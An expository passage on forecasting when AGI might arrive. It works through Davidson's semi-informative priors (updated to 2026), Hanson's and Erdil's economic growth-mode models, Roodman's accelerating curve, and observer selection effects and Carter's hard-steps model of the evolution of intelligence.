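- The third version spreads most of the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. This gives 22%.

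The evolution version makes AGI more likely by 2036 than the lifetime version does, even though it requires vastly more compute, because its trials start later. Under the lifetime version, AGI had roughly an even chance of arriving before 2020, so its absence is strong evidence that it is difficult to develop. Under the evolution version, hardly any trials had taken place by then, so there were few failures to lower the estimate.

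Averaging these with the research-based version gives 15%, with a range from 2% to 25%, which Davidson later trims to 22% at the top.

### Combining the rules

A forecaster who finds all these rules somewhat plausible can take a weighted average of them. The weights have to change as evidence arrives, which Davidson explains with the example of a red button. A coin toss has decided whether the button makes a popping sound on 80% of presses or on 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the button is probably the quiet kind, and by Bayes' rule the chance of a pop on the second press falls to about 14%. In the same way, a rule that made AGI likely by 2020 loses weight because AGI did not arrive.

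Davidson treats the possibility that AGI is impossible as one more rule. Suppose this rule starts with a weight of 20%, and the rest goes to a rule that counts calendar years as trials, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The weight on impossibility then rises to 23% by 2020, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% without the impossibility rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight on impossibility would rise to 67% by 2020. Davidson considers such a large shift implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

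In his central estimate, Davidson gives 30% weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible, which yields a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves compute out and gives 20% weight to impossibility, which yields 1% by 2036. His high estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, counts failures mostly from 2000 and assumes fast growth in research and spending, which yields 18% by 2036. He sets all the weights by intuition.

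### The forecast at the end of 2026

The calendar-year version is easy to bring up to date. After seventy failures and with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance for 2027 is 1/370. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. (This and the other figures for 2026 are arithmetic from Davidson's formulas and do not appear in his report.)

As with Laplace's rule, the forecast falls mostly because the period is shorter. For a full sixteen years from 2027, it would again be 4.2%. The model, like the rule, also doesn't take account of progress in AI, and Davidson admits that for some people, the most important evidence is how close AI is to AGI.

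With researcher-years still growing at 11% a year, the second version falls from 8% to 5%.

Compute is more complicated, because spending has not followed the scenarios. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By that figure, spending had already passed the level in Davidson's low scenario for 2036. At 2020 compute prices, $100 million bought about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, several times the amount at which the lifetime version gave AGI an even chance.

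Suppose the largest training run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, about 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The research-based version then adds 38 failed trials in six years, more than Davidson's low scenario had for the whole period to 2036. The forecast then depends on how much further compute grows. The last column combines all the rules using his central weights. The same calculation from the end of 2020 gives 7.4%, close to his unrounded 7.5%.

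| Largest training run by 2036 | Compute rule based on research, 1/300 | All rules together |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Davidson's $1 billion scenario) | 1.6% | 3% |
| 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP (his $100 billion scenario) | 5.5% | 4% |
| 10³³ FLOP (compute quadruples every year) | 11% | 6.5% |

If the end point stays where Davidson put it, faster growth in compute since 2020 has therefore lowered the forecast, because trials he expected in the 2030s have already taken place and failed. Faster growth raises the forecast only if we also expect far more compute by 2036 than he did. Quadrupling every year for a decade would multiply compute by a million, so the last row is close to an upper limit.

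Davidson anticipated part of this. He noted that people might rule out AGI before 2025 based on the state of the technology, and that doing so would cut his central forecast from 8.0% to 4.6%.

### Can past failure alone justify a low forecast?

Davidson's most useful claim is probably that the long record of failure to build advanced AI can't by itself justify putting the probability of success by 2036 much below 5%, because sceptics often rely on that record. He does think the record is a good reason not to go much above 15%. His formula can be used to test the first claim.

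In the model, a sceptic's forecast of 1.5% corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/1000, which 64 failures lower only to 1/1064. Without those failures, the forecast would have been 1.6%, so nearly all of the sceptic's pessimism comes from the starting probability in 1956.

Laplace's rule has no initial pessimism, so it shows the effect of the record alone. Counting from 1956, it gave 20% for 2036. Counting from 5000 BC, with early years given less weight, it gives 5.3% to 7.3%, which is roughly where the 5% comes from. After seventy failures and with only ten years left, the same calculation gives 3.3% to 4.5%, so the 5% should now be slightly lower.

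The claim depends on treating AGI as one problem of unknown difficulty. Davidson also considers the case where AGI requires several unrelated achievements. Suppose that three were still missing in 2020, and that people had been working on each since 1956. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The result is this low even though the forecaster started out very optimistic about each part, because the years of failure since 1956 lowered the estimates.

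This is a much better argument for a sceptic than the record alone, but it also assumes that three parts are missing and that they are independent. Nobody can know whether three are missing without looking closely at current AI systems, and Davidson points out that independence is a strong assumption. If AGI had a thousand parts and researchers had solved 997 of them, under this assumption those successes would be no evidence that the last three were solvable.

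The claim also fails when *v*, the number of virtual successes, is very small. With 0.1 virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast from 2020 is 2%. That forecast would suit someone who was sure in 1956 that AGI would be either very easy or extremely hard, since early failures would then suggest it was extremely hard. It would also suit someone who seriously suspected at the start that AGI was impossible, but was very optimistic in case it wasn't. Few people who cite the seventy years of failure hold either view.

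### What the critics said

Like Laplace's rule, the model gives every trial the same chance of success. One objection is that researchers build on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were. Davidson gives three answers to this objection in the report and discusses it at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

Davidson first suggests starting the count later, say in 1966, if the first decade was hopeless. He admits this is crude, because the chance would not have jumped from zero to its full value in one year.

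Davidson's second answer is to compare the simple model with more realistic ones. In one version, AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and the forecaster knows only that at least one is missing. Davidson keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%, the same as in the simple model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance by 2036 is then 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. It is higher because none of the 25% now falls in the early years, when AGI was practically out of reach. A version in which the steps must come in a fixed order gives similar results, and after about fifty years its annual chance of AGI is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

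The third answer is that the results depend mainly on the inputs, so any sensible curve with the same inputs would give a similar forecast. He calls this argument inconclusive, and it holds only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain, which in the models with many steps could be one or fifty. Somebody with good evidence about that number would get a very different forecast and have little use for the framework.

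Another reviewer disliked using a single probability distribution for this much uncertainty. A coin tested and found fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, though we know much more about the first. The number of virtual successes captures some of this difference, since a forecaster will change his mind faster about the unknown coin. Giving weights to many rules captures more of it. But Davidson then averages the rules into a single figure of 8%, which looks the same as an 8% based on thousands of cases. His range of 1% to 18% better describes what he knows.

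The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. This is a fair warning for anyone who quotes the 8%, because that figure depends on compute rules that rest on a single comparison from image recognition and some guesses about brains and evolution. Without those rules, it would be closer to 5%.

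A harsher commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, called the approach useless and wrote that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" as a clear-cut thing, let alone to give it a probability.

The mathematics provides a partial defence. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has exactly the same beliefs as one who starts at 1/20 and sees none, and both will respond to new failures in the same way. The model therefore doesn't depend on a particular starting year, and someone who finds an estimate for 1957 meaningless can start with a 1/370 chance for 2027 and update from there. Davidson himself gets his number mostly by asking how likely success was within fifty or a hundred years and working backwards, rather than by imagining the prospects of researchers in 1957.

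The commenter is right that the name overstates what the number means, because 1/300 was never a believable chance of AGI in 1957. The number reflects a judgement about a whole century of research, which a forecaster can check only against other long and difficult projects.

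## Two or three economic transformations as the sample

Davidson gets most of his first-trial probability by treating AGI as a difficult research project. A forecaster can also classify AGI by its effects, since it would probably change the economy as much as farming or industry did. The frequency of such changes is therefore evidence about AGI, and a forecaster can estimate that frequency without knowing anything about AI research. However, the sample contains only two cases, farming and industry, and possibly a third, the spread of human hunters that began about two million years ago.

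### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two million years of economic history with a few *growth modes*, periods in which world output doubles at a roughly steady pace.

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody measured output for most of history, so De Long inferred it from population. He could do this because people lived close to subsistence, and extra output mostly fed extra people. Hanson replaced De Long's earliest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with two newer estimates of the human population, about 10,000 in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

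He then assumed that each mode grows at its own constant rate from the start. A faster mode begins far too small to notice and eventually overtakes the slower one. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of the modes. This version needs four modes to fit the data, and Hanson has no clear interpretation for one of them, which starts to dominate in 1730 and doubles every 58 years. He prefers a version with three modes, in which an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* combine as

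(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1, this is the plain sum. A large *a* makes the switch to the faster mode sudden, and an *a* near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and *a* = 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output | Faster than previous mode by |
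|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times |

The last column is calculated by division. Hanson includes the growth of the largest animal brains only for comparison, since it isn't obviously economic growth. The 2020 date for industry was a projection. The industrial transition is so gradual in this fit that the new mode doesn't overtake the old one until then.

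Each completed mode of human economic growth multiplied output by a few hundred, and each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The date of the next mode is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. Using the number of doublings in the brain mode gives 2072. He gets 2067, 2075 and 2120 by counting only the growth of the industrial part of the economy. The four-mode version gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

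In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing his first results, Hanson (1998) suggested a transition within about fifty years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests that within the next century a new mode might appear". Little new history had accumulated in between, so the difference came from how he modelled it.

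Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the year 2000 with what happened. The four-mode version forecast a 35-fold rise in output, and the actual rise was 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his timing estimates were less reliable than his growth rate estimates.

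The growth rates haven't held up well either. The fitted values in his preferred version imply that world output should have doubled about thirteen years after 2000, but it took until 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

### Measuring the wait in doublings

Hanson gives possible dates but no probabilities. Ege Erdil, who also worked on the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, gives probabilities in *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. He measures each mode's length in doublings of world output. Hunting ended after 8.9 doublings and farming after about 7.5, while industry has lasted about 10 so far.

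Erdil first has to choose a probability distribution for these waits. In an exponential distribution, the chance of a transition is the same in every doubling, however long the mode has already lasted. He doesn't know this chance, so he starts with the Jeffreys prior for a rate, which is proportional to 1/λ, and updates it on the three modes. He gets his forecast by simulation, but it also follows from a short formula. The probability of no transition in the next *d* doublings is

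(1 + *d*/26.4)^(−2)

where 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula for two past events, with doublings in place of years.

The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, which matches Erdil's result. It gives a median wait of 11 doublings, or about 220 years at his figure of about twenty years per doubling. Erdil's median is about 7 doublings because he rounds the chance to 10% per doubling. The formula's median is longer because it accounts for the possibility that the true chance is much lower.

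Hanson and Erdil draw opposite conclusions from the length of the industrial mode. If modes tend to last for a similar number of doublings, the industrial mode is overdue to end, because it has outlasted both of its predecessors. But if the chance of a transition per doubling is constant and unknown, each further doubling without one is evidence that transitions are rare. The data slightly favour regular waits, since two exponentially distributed waits would be proportionally as close as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings only about 9% of the time. However, two completed waits are too few to establish a regular pattern.

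Erdil also tries a Pareto distribution, which makes extremely long waits much more likely. If *D* is the number of doublings in a mode, the probability that *D* + 1 exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α), with α unknown. With the same prior and the same three modes, the chance of a transition within two doublings falls from 14% to about 5%, and the median wait rises from 11 doublings to about 175. (These Pareto figures are calculated from his assumptions.)

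Erdil prefers the exponential version because he doubts that the economy could physically keep doubling for so long. This is a good reason, since 175 doublings would multiply world output by more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The sample also provides some support, because the three observations are five or six times as likely under the best-fitting exponential distribution as under the best-fitting Pareto distribution. Still, a forecaster who had only the sample, and no opinion about physical limits, would have to give the Pareto version some weight, which would move the median later.

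### From the next transition to AGI

A forecast of the next transition is a forecast of AGI only if AGI causes the transition or arrives at about the same time. Erdil defines *transformative AI* as AI that triggers the next transition, which is different from AGI. If a transition happens in the next hundred years or so, he puts the chance that AI will cause it at about 65%. He can't think of another technology on the horizon that could plausibly do it. He doesn't go higher because industry wasn't growing unusually fast in 1400, so people then could hardly have guessed that it would produce the next mode.

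He adds that if something else caused the transition, AGI would probably follow soon after, because an economy growing ten times faster would also speed up AI research. The 65% figure therefore matters less for forecasting AGI than it seems to.

In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, a comparison of forecasts for Epoch AI, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) interpret Erdil's model as giving a 3% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. These are close to the chances the formula gives for a transition from any cause, which are about 3%, 10% and 24%. Multiplying those by 65% would give 2%, 6% and 16%. The review's figures make sense if AGI follows soon after any transition, but they are too high for a forecast that AI will cause one. Epoch AI's staff, when asked how far they trusted five such models, gave this one an average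 weight of 16%, compared with 28% for Davidson's.

AGI could also arrive without a transition. Even very capable software might raise growth only slowly if people kept it out of many jobs, or if the economy ran short of energy or of machines for physical work. A forecaster who expects this should give AGI a higher probability than the transition, but can't work out how much higher from the record of past transitions.

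Erdil uses his 14% to work out how strong the evidence from current AI would have to be to justify a shorter timeline. A 14% chance of a transition within two doublings means odds of about 1 to 6. To raise these to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it is not. Erdil thought the AI progress he had seen was much weaker evidence than this.

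In his view, normal growth today isn't evidence against a transition, because past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance. At the current pace, that would be under ten years.

Hanson found one earlier sign of the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. A forecaster could similarly look for something already growing at the pace of the next mode, and Hanson suggests computer hardware, whose power was doubling every one to two years. But he also says that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. Scientific journals are easy to identify as an early sign only because we know that the industrial mode followed.

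### Davidson's upper limit

Davidson also counts two past transformations and uses them to set one of the upper limits on his first-trial probability. Two events in 10,000 calendar years would put that limit at 1/5000, but he makes the chance of a transformation in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, which raises the limit to 1/130. At that rate, two events take 260 years, so on a simple count he treats the past 10,000 years as equivalent to about 260 modern ones. This is consistent with his estimate that the 7,000 years before 1956 contained as much progress as 139 to 220 modern years.

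His formula gives AGI a 4.8% chance of arriving from 2027 to 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/130, compared with 2.6% if it is 1/300, his central value.

The limit is still an estimate from two events, for which the Poisson interval on the rate runs from about 1/1100 to 1/36. Davidson warns that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's, which makes this class less informative.

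He finds the class useful partly because it answers the common objection that AGI would be too huge a change to be realistic. If huge changes happen about once every 130 years at the modern rate of progress, the size of the change is a reason for some doubt, but not for dismissing AGI altogether.

### Years or doublings

All these forecasts use much the same two events and differ mostly in how they measure exposure. The table applies the formula (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−2) to five measures, where *T* is the exposure so far and *t* is the exposure still to come. It assumes world output keeps doubling every twenty years.

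| Unit of exposure | Exposure so far | Transition in the next 10 years | Transition in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 2 million BC | 2 million | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Calendar years since farming began | 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Doublings of world output | 26.4 | 3.7% | 29% |
| Years weighted by progress (Davidson) | 260 | 7% | 48% |
| Total output ever produced | all past output | 50% | over 99% |

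The last row follows from one of Hanson's suggestions about why modes change. If a larger economy makes proportionally more attempts to discover a new mode, each unit of output has the same chance of leading to one. Under steady growth, one more doubling produces about as much output as all of previous history, so a forecaster should expect about as many transitions in the next twenty years as in the past two million years.

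The choice of unit therefore changes the forecast for the next century from one in ten thousand to near certainty. Most other choices in this section matter far less. For example, switching from an exponential to a Pareto distribution reduces the chance within two doublings by a factor of three.

The record is good evidence against a constant chance of transition per calendar year. If the chance were constant, the hunting and farming modes should have lasted for roughly similar times, but hunting lasted about 300 times as long. A ratio that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

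A forecast based on calendar years also depends heavily on when the record starts. Starting with farming instead of the first human hunters raises the chance for the next century from 0.01% to 2%. (The 2% should strictly be 1%, because the event that opens a record doesn't count as evidence.) If time is measured in doublings instead, dropping both the hunting mode and the start of farming lowers the forecast only from 29% to 22%.

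Counting trials by total output has the same problem as counting every researcher-year as a trial. The chance of a transition in the next doubling stays at 75% no matter how many doublings have passed without one.

Doublings are a better unit than either of these, and they fit the common view that equal percentage improvements are about equally hard to achieve. But doublings look like the natural unit partly because of Hanson's figures for hunting and farming. The only other completed mode on which to test that choice is the doubtful case of growth in brain size, which lasted for twice as many doublings.

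The estimate also depends on how fast the economy grows in the future. Roodman describes a conventional forecast in which world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, the economy doubles in 28 years, and the chance of a transition in the next century falls from 29% to 22%.

### Do the transitions belong together?

People began farming by domesticating plants and animals, while industry grew out of machines, fossil fuels and science. Both events are called "transitions", but they may not have a common cause. If they shared only the faster growth that followed, we could infer little from their frequency about the chance of a third event with a different cause.

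Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, largely accepts this objection in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason to expect a pattern in the timing or speed of growth modes, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

Hanson offers a possible common cause for the transformations. A faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why nobody industrialised in 5000 BC. It would also make doublings a sensible unit, since they measure how far the economy has grown towards a threshold. But it doesn't show that there is another threshold, or that it is about as far away as the previous ones were.

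A defender of the count can also reply that people who expect today's growth rate to continue for another century are extrapolating too, and from a single growth mode. This is a fair answer to someone confident that growth will stay normal, but it doesn't address the objection that the record is too short to support either forecast.

The number of past transitions is uncertain. Hanson's four-mode version has three after the start of hunting, because it splits the industrial transition in two. Counting three transitions instead of two in the same 26.4 doublings raises the chance of another in the next century from 29% to 41%. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

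### Poor data

Hanson bases his hunting mode on two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. Erdil notes that this mode may have begun only around 200,000 BC, which would make it about ten times shorter.

Mistakes of this kind change Erdil's forecast only slightly. If the hunting economy grew by the same total amount in a tenth of the time, it still doubled 8.9 times. An error in the starting population matters slightly more. If there were four times as many early humans as Hanson assumed, the hunting economy doubled 6.9 times, and the chance of a transition in the next century rises from 29% to 31%.

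The damage to Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time is much greater. He says his three values of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks suggest a "remarkably precise estimate". If the doubling time for hunting was ten times shorter, farming grew only about 25 times faster than hunting, while hunting grew about 1,500 times faster than brains. The next doubling time could then be anything from a day and a half to three months.

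### A smooth curve instead of modes

Poor data also make it hard to tell whether growth ever came in distinct modes. The alternative is a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *s* · *Y*^*B*

Here *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, growth is steady. If *B* is above 0, every doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make *B* about 1.

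Roodman adds random shocks to this curve and fits it to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. If the next doubling took twenty years, the one after it would take about fourteen and the next about nine, and infinitely many would fit into 63 years. In Roodman's fit, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse.

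If economic growth has accelerated smoothly, farming and industry were small variations in one trend rather than separate events to count. The forecasts of Hanson and Erdil would then have no basis.

Curves like this have a poor record as forecasts. Roodman recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. The curve Hanson fitted for comparison became infinite in 2004. For world output to follow Roodman's own curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, it would have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but it had been growing at less than 4%.

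Hanson's modes fit his data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for his accelerating curve. Some of that improvement is expected, because the modes have eight adjustable parameters and the curve has three.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, tested whether growth accelerated along such a curve from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and was not convinced that it did. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but the population figures for earlier millennia are largely guesses and don't reliably distinguish a gradual acceleration from long periods of steady growth.

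The smooth curve has a simple explanation, which Karnofsky describes as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, which raise output and so support more people. The loop weakened when people in rich countries began having fewer children. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, even as incomes kept rising. AI that could do research might restore the loop, because a richer economy could then pay for more researchers without waiting for more people to be born. Karnofsky bases his case for explosive growth mainly on this kind of theory, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he treats the historical data only as further support.

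## Human intelligence as a sample of one

Economic history offers two or three cases, but human-level intelligence has appeared only once that we know of, when evolution produced our species. Some philosophers and technologists confidently conclude from this one case that engineers should be able to produce it too. They argue that evolution worked by blind trial and error, whereas engineers can plan ahead. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aeroplanes.

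The human brain proves that a physical object can have human-level intelligence, even if the brain came about by a freak accident. A forecaster who, like Davidson, assigns some probability to AGI being impossible can lower that probability because of this. But human-level intelligence could be possible and still be almost impossible to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument from evolution to AI therefore also needs the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Evolution's success on Earth may not support this premise as much as it seems to, because nobody would have been here to observe a failure.

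### The missing failures

Anyone who asks how often intelligence arises lives on a planet where it did, even if such planets are extremely rare. Suppose intelligence arises on one in ten planets with life under one theory, and on one in a trillion under another. The observation that it arose on Earth therefore has a probability of 1 under both theories, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because the evidence for an event could only have been seen by observers whose existence depends on it. If somebody had instead picked Earth at random and then found intelligence on it, this would be 100 billion times as likely under the first theory.

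The two theories fit equally well only if there are enough planets for intelligence to arise somewhere under either theory. If there are *N* planets and intelligence arises independently on each with probability *p*, the probability that it arises at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Planets with life | Intelligence somewhere, at one in ten | Intelligence somewhere, at one in a trillion | First divided by second |
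|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | one in a trillion | 100 billion |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 trillion | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Our existence would be good evidence for the higher rate if the universe had only a billion living planets, but no evidence if the universe were very large or infinite. In a far more extreme example from Shulman and Bostrom, intelligence arises on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the inhabitants of that planet still find that evolution produced intelligence there. The same effect could hide extraordinary luck in anything that intelligence required, including nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life and the layout of the Solar System.

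### Two ways of reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, and later find that its number is 10 or lower.

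Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Philosophers call this a reference class too, but it contains observers instead of past events. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you see a low number, heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would have a low number after heads but only 1% would after tails.

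Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Before you see the number, tails is therefore a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing a low number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

If the class of observers is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either theory under the self-sampling assumption (last row of the table). But the self-indication assumption favours the theory with one planet in ten by a factor of 100 billion, because that theory predicts 100 billion times as many observers. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example the factor is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

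However, the self-indication assumption doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. We live on a planet where intelligence took over four billion years to evolve, and we see no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. Fewer observers would be in this position if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under this assumption, the chance that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve is still negligible.

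That is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence about Earth. The same assumption would also make you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you had given this any chance beforehand. A forecaster who finds this hard to accept has to use the self-sampling assumption and look for details of evolutionary history that the selection effect did not guarantee.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

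Observers will always find that every ability they needed evolved at least once among their ancestors, but it need not have evolved anywhere else. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which people did not need. If one theory says that echolocation exists on every planet like ours and another says it exists on 1% of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 100.

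Intelligent animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree provide similar evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve a bucket of food. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the great apes in some abilities. It therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck for animals like these to evolve from a worm.

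But this evidence is only partly free of the bias. All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same worm, and nervous systems evolved only once. The worm may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved separately in many animals but all rely on proteins that a common ancestor already had.

None of these animals reached human-level intelligence either. Shulman's slides on the same subject list the remaining possibilities. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such animals, the last step may be very hard, or the worm's type of brain may have been unusually easy to extend. An octopus might also think in a way that can't be scaled up, like a chess program that plays brilliantly but can't do much else.

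The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the last steps to human-level intelligence are hard to evolve. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche for a dominant tool user. If the first such species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find themselves alone on their planets even if intelligence evolves easily.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that human intelligence took about as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable. On current estimates, complex life has had over four billion years to evolve and has roughly one billion left before the brightening Sun makes it impossible. Carter saw no reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared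 early. Since we didn't, he concluded that it is much longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

Carter explained the long typical time with a few *hard steps*, each essential and each unlikely to happen within the habitable window. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed within a window of length *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is

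(*t*/*T*)^*n*

and the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1).

Neither formula depends on how hard the steps are. A very unlikely step has about the same small chance of happening in any given million years, so on the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are scattered almost at random over the window. Making one step a thousand times harder makes such planets a thousand times rarer but hardly changes when the steps happen on them.

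Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about their average times, while the three hard ones take a quarter to a third of an hour each. A lock with an average time of a million years would, in those successes, take about as long as the other hard locks.

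The timing is therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, though not of how hard they were. With a window of 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion left, seven hard steps would have finished as early as ours on 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets. Twelve steps would have done so on 7%, and a hundred on about two in ten billion. Most published estimates are below twelve. Carter first suggested one or two, when scientists expected complex life to last about another five billion years. After they shortened this to about one billion, he raised his estimate to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). All these estimates depend heavily on one observed gap between our arrival and the end of the window.

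Shulman and Bostrom use the model to argue that selection effects could not have steadily accelerated the evolution of intelligence through hundreds of lucky breaks. They also infer that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that another occurred in those six million years is under 1%. This counts against the view that the human brain required a long series of very unlikely steps, but not against the view that it required a single one, because the model puts no limit on how unlikely one step can be.

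### The early start of life

Life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable, and many people have taken this as evidence that it arises easily. Spiegel and Turner tested this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) and showed clearly how the prior can dominate a sample of one.

They assume that life arises at an unknown constant rate λ. Let *a* be the time it took on Earth, and *b* the longest it could have taken while still leaving enough time for people to evolve. Since we had to find ourselves on a planet where life arose within *b*, the probability that it arose as early as *a* is

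(1 − e^(−λ*a*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*b*))

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. As λ shrinks, it approaches *a*/*b*. On Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates, *a* is 0.2 billion years and *b* is 3 billion, so the early start favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of 15. The factor is the same whether the low rate means one origin of life in a trillion years or one in a trillion trillion. On their conservative dates, where life took 0.8 billion years out of a possible 0.9 billion, the factor is only 1.1.

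They then tried three priors on the optimistic dates. The table shows how likely each makes it that life typically takes more than a billion years to arise. (The 12% is Spiegel and Turner's figure, and the other two in the last column follow from their formula.)

| Prior | Before using the early start | After using it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Uniform over the logarithm of the rate | 50% | 12% |
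| Uniform over the average wait | 99.9% | 99.4% |

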